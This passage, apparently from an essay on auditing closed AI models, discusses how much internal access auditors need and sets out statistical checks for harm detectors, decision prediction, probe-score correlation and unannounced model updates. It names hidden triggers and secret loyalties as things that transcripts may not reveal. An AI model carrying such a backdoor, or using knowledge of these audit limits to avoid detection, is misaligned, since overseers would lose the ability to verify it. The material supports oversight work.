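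Developers can reduce the risk of leaks without keeping auditors out. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box* access, in which an auditor can run any analysis through an interface but can't copy the weights. They also suggest secure research sites and legal agreements like those auditors use in other industries. These arrangements cost money and need the developer's cooperation, whereas an embedding model runs on the auditor's own computer.

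How much internal access matters depends on what the auditor is looking for. The comparison by Guan and colleagues suggests that she loses little accuracy in detecting harmful replies if she reads text instead of internals. If she is looking for a secret loyalty or a hidden trigger, the relevant text may never appear in her transcripts, so the case for internal access is much stronger.

The rules have mostly let developers decide how much access auditors get. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the rules in January 2024, they found no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and official calls for audits often didn't specify what auditors should be able to see. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.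 According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, access to the most advanced systems was still at the developer's discretion in 2026.

### Checks for each claim

For each thing she wants to claim, the auditor needs a test that would come out differently if the claim were false.

Before an overseer claims that her encoder detects harm in a text, she should check that it beats a text baseline trained on the same labels, and then test it on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. People should label at least some of the test set. If another language model provides all the labels, the encoder will look accurate even when it makes the same mistakes as that model.

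Before the overseer claims that she can predict the closed model's decisions, she has to find out whether the model or a filter made them. She should also send each request twice to see how consistent the decisions are. If the model departs from its usual decision 5% of the time, two runs will agree on about 90% of requests, and even a perfect predictor of its usual decision will be right only 95% of the time. It is fairer to compare her accuracy with that ceiling than with 100%. Then she needs to compute the disagreement statistic with a second chat model.

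She can't support a claim about the model's internal harm scores without getting some of those scores. The developer could run an agreed probe on requests that she has chosen, after she has put her own predictions on record. A high correlation between the two sets of scores would not be enough, because both may simply follow the same correct labels. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.7 with whether the request is harmful. If they had nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would still be

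0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

If she observes 0.60, the correlation that remains after accounting for the labels is

(0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.22

With 100 requests, the standard error is about 0.1, so the link is barely distinguishable from chance. With 1,000 requests, the standard error falls to about 0.03, and the link is clear.

Even then, the link might come from features of the text that every model picks up, such as violent vocabulary. The overseer can check this by comparing the same predictions with an open model's harm scores. If they fit the open model just as well, she has found something that models share. That may be enough to estimate the closed model's scores on ordinary requests, but it is unlikely to show where the closed model is unusual.

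Testing the control claim requires changing the model's hidden states, which an auditor could do through the kind of interface that Casper and colleagues propose.

She will also have to repeat her checks when the developer updates the model. Asking the fixed questions again can help her notice an unannounced update. She can measure the distance between the model's new and old answers, then compare it with the distance between two batches of old answers, which shows how much is noise. If the answers have clearly changed, her refusal labels may be out of date. Even if the answers stay the same, the hidden states may have changed, and any internal scores the developer gave her for the old version may no longer apply.
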